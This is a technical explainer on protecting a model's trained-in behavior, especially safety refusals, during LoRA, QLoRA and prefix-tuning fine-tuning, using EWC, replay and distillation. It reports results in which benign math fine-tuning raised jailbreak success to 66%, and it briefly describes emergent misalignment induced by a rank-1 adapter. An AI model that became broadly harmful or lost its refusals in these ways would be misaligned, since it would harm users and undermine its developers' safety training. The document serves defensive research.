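# Protecting trained-in behavior during adapter fine-tuning: how EWC, replay and distillation carry over to LoRA, QLoRA and prefix tuning

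## Background: forgetting, its classic remedies and adapters

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on new data, usually a small dataset for one task, such as a company's support tickets or worked mathematics problems. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that turn input text into output text. The model's existing abilities depend on the same weights, so fine-tuning can damage old abilities while it adds new ones. The severe form of this damage is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes how neural networks tend to lose earlier learning rapidly and drastically when they learn something new. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that looks for ways to avoid this.

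Fine-tuning a language model that was trained to be safe can weaken abilities such as refusing harmful requests, answering honestly and following instructions. Trained-in behavior means whatever the model did reliably before the new fine-tuning. The reference model is the model just before that fine-tuning began.

### Two tasks, one set of weights

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on two tasks in sequence. The first task was safety, with 5,000 harmful prompts paired with detailed refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that only look harmful. The second task represented a customer's data and used 5,000 problems from GSM8K, a collection of multi-step math problems, none of which contained anything harmful. As in commercial fine-tuning services, the provider runs the training but does not control what the customer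 uploads. After three passes over the math problems, the model complied with 66.0% of harmful test requests, averaged over three test sets. This share is called the attack success rate (ASR).

The ASR depended heavily on the second task. It was 46.4% with Python code in place of math, and only 6.2% with sentiment labels for movie reviews. One plausible reason, which the experiment does not isolate, is that sentiment labels are very short answers, so training on them disturbs less of how the model writes at length.

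Training on the math problems minimizes a loss that counts only errors on those problems, so a weight changes whenever that helps with math, regardless of what the weight contributed to refusals. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) gives this as the cause of forgetting in general. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) trained simple networks on one set of data after another and saw drastic forgetting of the first, even after little training on the second. Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

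The network has room for both tasks, since it learns both when their examples are interleaved during training. Kirkpatrick and colleagues add that a large network has many weight settings that perform equally well, so a good setting for task two probably lies close to the one found for task one. Ordinary fine-tuning has no loss term that steers the weights toward that nearby setting.

Besides causing forgetting, fine-tuning can train a model on data that directly contradict its earlier training. When Alssum and colleagues made harmful questions with compliant answers a tenth of the customer's data, the attack success rate (ASR) after math training rose to 76.7%. Earlier behavior is harder to protect in this case with a method that only prevents drift.

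The 66% figure comes from a base model with thin safety training, only 10,000 examples, so it is a poor guide to how much a commercial chat model would change. Such models are still affected, though. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had aligned, though less than training on harmful data did. Harmless fine-tuning can also make a model refuse more often. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model from 82% to 95%. More refusals are welcome on harmful requests but a nuisance on harmless ones that look sensitive, so refusal rates should be measured on both.

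### Three classic remedies

A weight penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows as weights move away from their old values. In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the standard example, Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare this penalty to a spring on each weight, stiffer for weights that mattered more to the old task. EWC needs old examples only to estimate the stiffness, before the new training starts.

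Replay mixes examples from the old task into the new training data, so the loss again includes errors on that task. The examples can be stored originals or substitutes generated by a model. Van de Ven and colleagues consider replay perhaps the most widely used approach and note that relatively small amounts of old data can be enough.

Distillation trains the model to match the outputs or internal states of another model, here the reference model. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, applied it to image classifiers without any old data. They recorded the old network's outputs on the new task's images and trained the network to keep producing them.

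Each remedy can interfere with learning the new task, a trade-off known as the stability-plasticity dilemma. Replay also needs old data, and Han, Song and Park (2026) observe in *A Deafening Silence* that the original training data of language models are often unavailable. EWC needs extra memory. In *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the overhead for a large pretrained model at three times the model's size, because training must hold a frozen copy of the old weights and an equally large table of importances.

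### Adapters

That drawback applies when fine-tuning updates every weight, but much fine-tuning now freezes the whole model and trains an adapter, a small set of additional parameters. The adapter methods covered here are LoRA, its memory-saving variant QLoRA, and prefix tuning.

**LoRA.** Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation. A layer of the frozen model multiplies its input vector h by a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds a trainable change ΔW = BA, the LoRA update, so that the layer computes

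y = W₀h + BAh.

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. A reduces the input to r numbers, B expands those to d numbers, and the layer adds the result to the output of its original weights. B starts at zero and A at random values, so ΔW is zero when training begins and the model is identical to the reference model. In practice, the product is multiplied by a constant α/r, which reduces the need to retune the training settings when the rank changes. This factor can be folded into B, so the update can still be written as ΔW = BA.

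A 4096 by 4096 matrix, an ordinary size in a 7-billion-parameter model, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries each, which makes 131,072 trainable parameters, or 0.8% of the full matrix. These few parameters can still change every weight, because the product BA is again a 4096 by 4096 matrix and in general all 16.8 million of its entries are nonzero. Low rank means that the layer responds in a new way to at most 16 independent directions of its input, and that its output changes along at most 16. Without a further constraint, training sets those directions only to fit the new data.

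For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. When they applied it at rank 4 to two of the matrices in each attention layer, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

A LoRA adapter can be merged into the model or kept separate and detachable. Merging computes W₀ + BA once and stores the sum in place of W₀, which removes the delay the adapter would otherwise add when the model runs. Subtracting BA recovers W₀, up to rounding error. Hugging Face's documentation page *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* shows how one model can hold several detachable adapters, switch between them or disable them all. With the adapter off, the model in memory is the reference model, so a training program that uses the classic remedies can look up old weights or compute old outputs without loading a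 second copy.

**QLoRA.** Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) reduce the memory a frozen base model takes up by storing its weights in 4-bit precision, which allows 16 possible values per weight before scaling. They divide each matrix into blocks of 64 weights, rescale each block by its largest absolute value, and round every weight to one of the 16 levels. The levels are based on the quantiles of a normal distribution because trained weights are roughly normally distributed. They also compress the scaling constants.

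During training, the program converts each stored 4-bit matrix back to 16 bits whenever a layer needs it, and multiplies in 16 bits. The error signal passes back through the frozen matrices to the adapter, whose 16-bit entries are the only numbers that change. Fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model this way takes less than 48 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one professional graphics card, compared with more than 780 gigabytes for ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning. The method is still in use; *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) applies it to predicting what proteins do.

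Dettmers and colleagues also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on large models when applied to all linear layers, but not when applied only to the query and value matrices of the attention layers, as was usual at the time. The choice of rank hardly mattered. Adapting all linear layers changes the computation in every layer of the model.

**Prefix tuning** (Li and Liang, 2021) trains extra key and value vectors and leaves the model's weight matrices unchanged. In a transformer's attention layers, each token of text has a key and a value. A later token compares its query with the keys before it and takes a weighted average of the corresponding values. Prefix tuning puts its extra vectors in front of the text's keys and values at every layer, where they act like a short prompt that doesn't correspond to actual words. On turning data tables into text, Li and Liang got results comparable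 to full fine-tuning with 0.1% as many trainable parameters, but prefix tuning did somewhat worse on summarization.

In a model with 32 layers, whose keys and values each have 4096 entries, a 10-position prefix has 10 × 32 × 2 × 4096 trainable parameters, or about 2.6 million. Prefix tuning produces no ΔW to merge into the weights. The prefix comes before all the text, so it can influence the activations at every text position.

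### What a frozen base guarantees

Removing a detachable adapter restores the reference model bit for bit. A developer who dislikes the result of fine-tuning can therefore discard the adapter, and one stored model can serve many customers, each with a private adapter.

The guarantee holds only if the trained-in behavior is in the frozen part. If a team trained its refusals into a LoRA adapter and now continues training the same adapter on math, switching it off brings back a base model that never learned to refuse. Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Mixtures of SubExperts for Large Language Continual Learning*, likewise warn that reusing one adapter for successive tasks can cause interference even though the base never changes. The remedy is to merge the safety adapter into the base model first, then train a new adapter for the new task.

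Customers use the model with the adapter on. BA acts on every input that passes through the layer, whether or not it involves math, and freezing W₀ does not limit what the sum W₀ + BA does. Alssum and colleagues' 66% came from a rank-8 LoRA adapter on a frozen model.

Adapter fine-tuning can damage general skills too. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a reasoning model trained with a rank-8 adapter lost much of its performance on two competitive programming tests and did significantly worse than after full fine-tuning. Other comparisons favor LoRA. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a text classifier that is small by current standards, on four tasks in a row. The model forgot less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning but ended with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%, so part of LoRA's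 stability may reflect weaker learning.

A smaller adapter does not necessarily change behavior less. In emergent misalignment, a model becomes broadly harmful after training on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code. The Alignment Forum post *model organisms for emergent misalignment* produced this effect with a single rank-1 adapter, which would have 8,192 parameters on a 4096 by 4096 matrix. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), broad misalignment fell close to zero as the rank rose from 1 to 64, while the model wrote insecure code more often. The extra capacity seems to have let the model learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. This held for a model with 32 billion parameters but not for smaller ones, so the result does not justify using high rank in general.

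One could also switch the adapter on only for requests that belong to its task. *COLA* (Mandivarapu, 2025) keeps one adapter per task and, when no task label is supplied, picks the adapter under which the incoming text is most predictable. This suits a dialogue system with well-separated topics, but it is weak protection for refusals because the person who writes a harmful request also controls the text used to choose the adapter. Many products have only one adapter anyway, and it is always on.

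### Where a constraint can act, and on which inputs

If freezing the base does not protect the old behavior, training has to include a constraint that does. In a single layer y = Wh, with W = W₀ + ΔW, such a constraint can act in three places.

- Weights: keep W close to W₀, which for LoRA means keeping ΔW small, or small in the entries that matter.
- Activations: keep the layer's result y close to what the reference model computes at the same point for the same text.
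- Outputs: keep the model's final probabilities for the next token close to those of the reference model, and leave everything inside free to move.

The size of a weight update ΔW caps the change in the output y for an input of given length, but does not determine it. For example, a rank-1 LoRA update ΔW = baᵀ, where a and b are vectors, changes the output for an input h by b times the inner product of a and h. If a is orthogonal to h, the output does not change, however large b is. If a points along h, an update of the same size has its full effect. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) raised the same worry about whole networks in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, that distance between weights may be a poor proxy for distance between the functions the networks compute.

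Layers also affect one another. Write h₀ and y₀ for the layer's input and result in the reference model. Then

y − y₀ = W₀(h − h₀) + ΔWh.

The first term is the change that arrives from earlier layers and passes through this layer's original weights, and the second is the change this layer adds. In prefix tuning, ΔW is zero in every layer, so a constraint on the model's weights is always satisfied even though the model's behavior changes.

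The size of a change in activations is just as loosely related to the change in outputs. A large shift in y may have little effect on later layers, while a small shift in a particular direction may make the model comply with a request it used to refuse.

So methods differ in which quantity they hold fixed and on which inputs they measure it. A method may use no inputs, the new task's data, or protected prompts, which are inputs chosen because the model's old behavior on them must be preserved. For an aligned model, protected prompts would include harmful requests, harmless requests that look sensitive, and a sample of ordinary questions. The table classifies some familiar methods by the quantity they hold fixed and the inputs they use.

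| Held fixed | No inputs | New task's data | Protected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | An equal pull on every weight toward its old value | Little used, since importance measured here reflects the new task | EWC, with importance measured on old-task examples |
| Activations | Impossible without inputs | Matching the last hidden state on the customer's data, as Alssum and colleagues do | Matching hidden states on stored prompts |
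| Outputs | Impossible without inputs | The original method of Li and Hoiem | Matching the reference model's stored outputs; replay |

Replay fits its cell only loosely because it trains toward stored answers, which may differ from what the reference model would have produced. If the reference model supplies the answers, replay becomes distillation on protected prompts. Van de Ven and colleagues note that the literature often blurs the two.

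Pulling every weight equally toward its old value has the lowest overhead of the methods in the table. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it on image tasks and found that it reduced forgetting, but because it protected all weights equally, it left the network too little freedom to learn the second task properly. With EWC, which differs only in using old examples to set how strongly each weight is pulled, the network forgot less and still learned the second task.

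Measuring on the new task's data is convenient because the data are already available. Li and Hoiem acknowledged that new images may sample the old task's domain poorly, but the method still worked well in their experiments. Van de Ven and colleagues expect it to work when old and new inputs have similar structure, such as when both are natural photographs, but see no guarantee otherwise. Math problems and requests for help with a crime are both English text, but they have little else in common. A constraint measured only on math problems affects refusals only indirectly, through any computation the two share. It also constrains the model on the inputs where the customer wants it to change.

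Protected prompts avoid both difficulties, but someone has to write or collect them, and any behavior they don't exercise is protected indirectly at best. According to van de Ven and colleagues, how to choose such inputs well is still largely an open question.

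## Setting a baseline: what to measure and what low rank protects by itself

Before adding any constraint, a team should run plain LoRA on the new data as a baseline, taking the same measurements before and after to see how much damage it does to the model. Some runs do very little, so without this baseline the team could credit a method with preventing damage that would not have happened.

### Four measurements, taken twice

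The new-task score is accuracy on held-out examples of the customer's task. Without it, a run that learned nothing looks like perfect protection.

General skill is what the model can do outside that task. Fine-tuning can reduce it sharply. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), general capability scores fell by 33.2 percentage points on average after fine-tuning. Losing general skill also worsens answers on the new task when a request needs both. For example, if a user wants a math problem solved in lowercase letters only, a model that has learned the math but forgotten how to follow such instructions fails the request.

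*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) uses a test suite that could serve as a template. Its nine categories are code, instruction following, factual accuracy, general knowledge, commonsense reasoning, pronoun resolution, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and refusal of harmful prompts. The factual-accuracy test comes closest to measuring honesty, although a model can also fail it through ignorance. The paper averages the suite into one number, which is risky for an aligned model. If the score for refusing harmful prompts fell by 45 points and the other eight scores held steady, an equally weighted average would fall by only 5.

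So the attack success rate (ASR) needs to be reported separately. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) computes it by searching each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" and counting every answer without one as a successful attack. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it misclassifies refusals in unusual words and apologies followed by full instructions. The paper therefore adds a second score: a judge model rates each answer from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

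The over-refusal rate shows whether a model with a low ASR also refuses safe prompts. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of 0% but is useless. XSTest, a common benchmark for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 contrasting prompts that are unsafe. The over-refusal rate is the share of the 250 safe prompts that the model refuses.

All four numbers should appear beside the reference model's own score. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on four chat models and asked each model 1,840 harmful questions before and after training. The table gives their results for GSM8K, the math problems from the previous section. "Harmful" is the share of answers that Llama Guard 3, a Meta safety classifier, flagged as unsafe.

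| Model | Math accuracy before | Math accuracy after | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.7% | 35.8% | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 57.7% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 44.4% | 76.8% | 6.8% | 7.0% |

Qwen-3-4B became far safer and Llama-3.1-8B became somewhat less safe, although the four models look similar in the last column alone. The change in Qwen-3-8B is too small to interpret, because with 1,840 questions the sampling error on a rate near 7% is about 0.6 points.

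### Why safety scores depend on capability

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers often choose fine-tuning settings arbitrarily, although the settings affect the safety result. SaLoRA and SafeLoRA are two well-known LoRA variants meant to preserve safety. Their developers adapted different layers, trained with different settings, asked different harmful questions and used different judges, so nobody can tell from the published numbers which works better. Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose choosing the settings that give the best accuracy on the new task, as a practitioner would, and then measuring that model's safety.

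Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that in most of their runs, harmful answers became more common during the first one or two passes over the data and then rarer again, while task accuracy generally kept rising until the fifth and last pass. They don't know why safety recovers. An experimenter who stops after one pass to save time may report damage that is mostly gone from the checkpoint a customer would use.

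Measuring capability also exposes false alarms. After training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the most accurate version of Qwen-3-4B had a harmful rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0%. But training on ARC had taught models to answer with one letter, and they often did so even when asked for help with a crime. Llama Guard labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Phrase matching would too, because a single letter contains no refusal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of the answers to safety questions, which measures how improbable the text is under a separate language model. High perplexity is a sign that someone should read the answers before trusting the ASR.

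Even when a model's answers are coherent, the choice of safety test can reverse the conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K ended up safer than its reference model on one benchmark and less safe on another. As Llama-3.2-1B was trained on general instructions, one judge rated fewer of its answers harmful while another rated more of them compliant. Harmfulness and compliance are different measures because a model can comply with a sensitive request by giving a harmless answer. A team should use more than one benchmark and keep the prompts and judge the same before and after fine-tuning.

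Reporting capability alongside safety also changes how a protective method looks. SafeLoRA edits the finished LoRA update to make it safer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint reduced harmful answers to 2.5% but cut math accuracy from 68.5% to 49.7%. Another checkpoint, chosen for accuracy, kept math accuracy at 67.8% with 3.2% harmful answers. On safety alone, the first checkpoint would look better, even though its harmful answer rate is only 0.7 points lower and its math accuracy is 18 points lower.

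The study tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. It also used only the 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, so it does not show whether the models that became safer also began to refuse harmless requests.

### Stability and plasticity

When a model goes through several rounds of fine-tuning, two summary numbers are useful. Stability measures how much of the earlier tasks the model keeps, and plasticity how well it learns each new one. Zheng and colleagues normalize both so that easy and hard tasks count alike. Let A(t, i) be the accuracy on task i after training on task t, with T tasks in all. Let M(i) be the best accuracy the model had on task i at any point before training on the last task, and R(i) the accuracy of a model trained on task i alone. Then

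stability = 1 − the average over i = 1, …, T − 1 of (M(i) − A(T, i)) / M(i)

plasticity = the average over i = 1, …, T of A(i, i) / R(i).

Here is an invented example with three tasks.

| Accuracy (%) | Ticket replies | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 (tickets) | 80 | – | – |
| After task 2 (math) | 72 | 60 | – |
| After task 3 (code) | 60 | 54 | 45 |
| Trained on this task alone | 80 | 75 | 50 |

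The model lost (80 − 60)/80 = 0.25 of its best score on tickets and (60 − 54)/60 = 0.10 on math. The average loss is 0.175, so stability is 0.825. This average leaves out code because no later training could have damaged it. The plasticity ratios are 80/80 = 1, 60/75 = 0.8 and 45/50 = 0.9, which average to 0.9.

These formulas cover only tasks learned during the sequence. To include refusals, a team can treat them as a task the model learned before the sequence began, with the reference model's refusal rate (1 − ASR) as the starting score. Normalizing can then hide a serious change. If the model refused 98% of harmful requests before and refuses 96% now, its stability on refusals is 0.98, but it complies with twice as many harmful requests. Averaging over tasks can also hide a large loss on one of them. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder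 Fine-Tuning* extended the BERT experiment from four tasks to six, and average forgetting under LoRA remained low even though the model forgot a great deal of one task, recognizing paraphrases. The raw scores for each behavior belong in the report alongside the summary.

On four image-recognition benchmarks, Zheng and colleagues measured plasticity of 97.6% to 99.6% for plain LoRA, but stability of 78.6% to 87.6%. The three methods they compared it with, which all include some protection against forgetting, were more stable on every benchmark. On these tasks, low rank did not hinder learning or prevent forgetting.

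### The case for low rank

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known evidence that low rank protects a model in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and on math, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. One set of runs used question-answer pairs, with 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for math, repeated up to 16 times. The other set continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages. They measured forgetting as the fall in average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a story), WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) and ARC-Challenge (the harder ARC questions).

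LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in the code runs. After training on code questions, the average was 50.9% for LoRA at rank 64 and 41.4% for full fine-tuning. After training on 20 billion tokens of raw code, it was 61.7% for LoRA at rank 256 and 54.5% for full fine-tuning. In math, LoRA at rank 256 had almost no advantage after 16 passes over the questions, with 56.7% against 55.9% for full fine-tuning.

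LoRA also learned less at the usual ranks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, full fine-tuning on code questions scored 49.7%. LoRA scored 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64 after four passes, and caught up only at rank 256, with 49.8%. To find out why, Biderman and colleagues examined the weight changes that full fine-tuning makes during continued pretraining on code. Accounting for 90% of the change in a matrix took 10 to 100 times as many independent directions as a typical LoRA rank provides. They add that a good low-rank solution may still exist, even if full fine-tuning does not usually find it.

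### Forgetting less by learning less

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, so an adapter trained with a learning rate of zero learns nothing and forgets nothing. Weaker training reduces both learning and forgetting, so a low forgetting score alone is not evidence of protection. In the raw-code runs, the best LoRA model solved 22.4% of HumanEval after 20 billion tokens, about what full fine-tuning had reached after 4 billion. The two models had therefore learned different amounts by 20 billion tokens, which makes their forgetting scores at that point hard to compare. Biderman and colleagues addressed this by plotting learning against forgetting. By that standard, LoRA at rank 256 was still better than full fine-tuning on code questions, but full fine-tuning was slightly better on math questions.

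In the BERT experiment, average forgetting was 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning, but the LoRA adapter was probably undertrained. Both methods used the same learning rate, whereas Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA's lower accuracy also suggests that it learned less. Training only BERT's final classifier, with no low-rank matrices, kept forgetting nearly as low, so freezing most of the model seems to have mattered more in this experiment than the low-rank form of the update.

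Learning less explains only part of why LoRA forgets less. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa, another small text classifier, separately on each of six tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning had equal accuracy, and LoRA still forgot less.

### How a low-rank update causes forgetting

Shuttleworth and colleagues also found a specific way LoRA does damage. A singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces σuvᵀ, where u and v are unit-length directions and σ is the strength of the piece. Full fine-tuning left a matrix's strongest directions almost unchanged, but after LoRA, some of the strongest directions resembled none of the old ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these new directions intruder dimensions.

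To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, they took the strongest one in each matrix and scaled it by a factor λ after training, so that the weights became

W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ.

Multiplying the piece by λ leaves it unchanged at λ = 1 and removes it at λ = 0. For a rank-256 adapter trained on math, λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Scaling down original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. So part of what the adapter learned damaged the old skills and contributed almost nothing to the new task.

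Higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. LoRA also forgot more when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Each merge added new intruder dimensions, and the lowest ranks forgot the most. This is the opposite of the BERT result, and the low learning rate in the BERT runs is one plausible reason. A team that merges its safety adapter once, as the previous section advised, faces little risk from this. If it then merges an adapter for every customer project, it should repeat all its measurements after each merge.

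Low rank can also fail to protect a model when the training data is narrow. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, filling each training batch with paraphrases of a single fact. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate test of factual knowledge, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with their method, which learned the new facts just as well. Their method needs a model with a special memory layer of a million slots. Unlike LoRA, it selects which parameters to update at each step, changing only the few hundred slots that the current fact uses much more than ordinary text does.

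Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026), in *When One Adapter Speaks for Many*, found considerable overlap between adapters for different tasks, so adapters can't be counted on to end up in different directions and avoid interfering with one another. They trained an image classifier on a sequence of tasks with a new LoRA adapter for each. After each task, a learned switch determined whether the new adapter was needed or the earlier ones sufficed. The switch discarded 20% to 70% of the adapters, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. On one benchmark with 20 tasks, six or seven adapters were enough.

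Overlap lets the model use what it learned on one task for another, but it also means low rank does not keep a new update away from directions an old task uses. Some methods therefore force each new adapter to be orthogonal to the earlier ones. However, the evidence for overlap comes from tasks made by dividing up a single image collection, which have much in common, so refusals and math problems may overlap far less.

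These comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning show how low rank affects general knowledge and skill, but none of them measured refusals. Low rank does not guarantee safety, since Alssum and colleagues' rank-8 adapter had an attack success rate of 66%.

### Comparing methods at equal new-task performance

Comparing methods fairly means measuring how much each one forgets at the same new-task score. This requires running each method at several learning rates and saving checkpoints during each run. Each checkpoint gives one point on a plot of new-task score against forgetting, and the best points form the method's trade-off curve.

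The learning rate deserves this attention because it affects how much a model forgets even when the new-task result stays the same. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models and compared checkpoints with the same training loss. Those trained at higher learning rates had lost more general skill. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports the same for much smaller models trained on English and then on Spanish.

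Rofin and colleagues explain the effect by looking at single training steps. Doubling the size of a step roughly doubles how far the model's internal activations move from those of the reference model, but it less than doubles the reduction in loss, because going further in the same direction brings diminishing returns. Many small steps therefore reach a given loss with less total drift than a few large ones.

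Whether LoRA appears to forget less than full fine-tuning can depend on which learning rates are compared. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. LoRA forgot less when each method used the learning rate that gave its best new-task score, as Biderman and colleagues had found. But across all learning rates, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. For every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2, some fully fine-tuned checkpoint had learned at least as much and forgotten less. This held when fine-tuning used the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as pretraining. Higher LoRA ranks also gave better trade-offs than lower ones, contrary to the idea that a lower rank protects more.

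Plain LoRA is still a strong baseline for someone who has already decided to train an adapter. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares it with other adapter methods, choosing each method's learning rate by task score. LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. PiSSA, a variant that initializes the adapter from the strongest directions of the existing weights, often forgot more.

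A team has to pick one checkpoint from the curve. Joshi and colleagues suggest setting a forgetting budget, the largest loss of old skill one will accept, and taking the checkpoint with the highest new-task score within it. Forgetting can be reduced with little loss on the new task. In one of their experiments, lowering the learning rate and batch size for a model learning to call software tools reduced its new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more of its old skills. For an aligned model, it makes sense to set separate budgets for general skill, ASR and over-refusal, so that a gain in one cannot offset a loss in another. The prompts used to choose a checkpoint should differ from those used for the final report, because the best score from many runs on one set of prompts is partly due to luck.

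Suppose plain LoRA at its most accurate setting scores 70% on the new task with an ASR of 12%, and a run with a protective penalty scores 68% with an ASR of 5%. The second run gives fewer than half as many harmful answers, but if plain LoRA at a lower learning rate also scores 68% with an ASR of 5%, the penalty has achieved no more than smaller training steps would have.

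## Penalizing weight changes: EWC on a LoRA update

EWC most heavily penalizes changes to the weights that matter most to the old behavior. LoRA trains the entries of B and A, but the old behavior depends on the entries of W₀. The penalty therefore has to reflect how changes in B and A affect the full matrix, and the most obvious way of applying EWC to an adapter doesn't do this correctly.

### From Bayes' rule to a quadratic penalty

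Kirkpatrick and colleagues treat training as a search for the most probable weights θ given the data. If the old and new data are independent, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | old, new) = log p(new | θ) + log p(θ | old) − log p(new).

The term log p(new | θ) is the negative of the new task's loss, and log p(new) does not depend on θ. The old data enter only through log p(θ | old), which measures how plausible each setting of the weights was after the old training.

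Nobody can compute that term exactly for a large neural network. EWC uses the Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian centered on the old weights θ* in its place. Chen and Garner (2024), in *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, write out the step. Call the term f(θ) and expand it to second order around θ*:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*).

H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at θ*. The expansion has no first-order term because the gradient is zero if the old training ended at a peak of f. Language-model training usually stops before reaching a peak, so this assumption holds only roughly.

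EWC then replaces −H with the Fisher information matrix F, multiplied by the number of old examples. Near a minimum of the old loss the two agree. F also needs only first derivatives, and it never produces a negative penalty. But it has an entry for every pair of weights, about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a 7-billion-parameter model, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight. The training loss becomes

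L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where Fᵢ is the average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)² over old inputs x and over outputs y drawn from the old model's own probabilities.

If L_new and F are both averages per example, the derivation sets λ to the number of old examples divided by the number of new ones. In practice people tune λ, and the values that work best can be millions of times larger than this ratio.

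For a small change Δθ, the quantity ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ approximates the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the old and new models' outputs on the old inputs. EWC is therefore a way to hold outputs on old inputs roughly fixed without running those inputs during training. The approximation is good only for small changes, and dropping the off-diagonal entries of F makes it worse. Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, so that all four entries of F are 1. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged, but the diagonal penalty is 1 (with λ = 1). If both weights rise by 1, the penalty should be 2, but the diagonal version is still 1.

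### Estimating the Fisher information

The original EWC paper doesn't explain in detail how to compute F. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found several versions in public code. The exact version computes a gradient for every possible label of an example, squares each one and weights it by the model's probability for that label. A sampled version draws one label from those probabilities. The empirical version uses the correct label from the dataset. Two popular libraries use a shortcut that adds up the gradients in a batch before squaring. Gradients of +1 and −1 then cancel, and the weight looks unimportant even though both examples depend on it.

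Van de Ven compared these versions of the Fisher computation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, split into five tasks. Final accuracy was 84.9% with the exact Fisher, 83.8% with sampling, 83.3% with the empirical version, 83.4% with the batched one and 69.5% without EWC. The exact version reached 84.6% with only 500 examples, so using fewer examples seems better than using a cruder formula. On an easier benchmark, all the versions scored about the same, but their best λ differed by orders of magnitude. A λ taken from someone else's code is therefore nearly useless unless that code computes the Fisher the same way.

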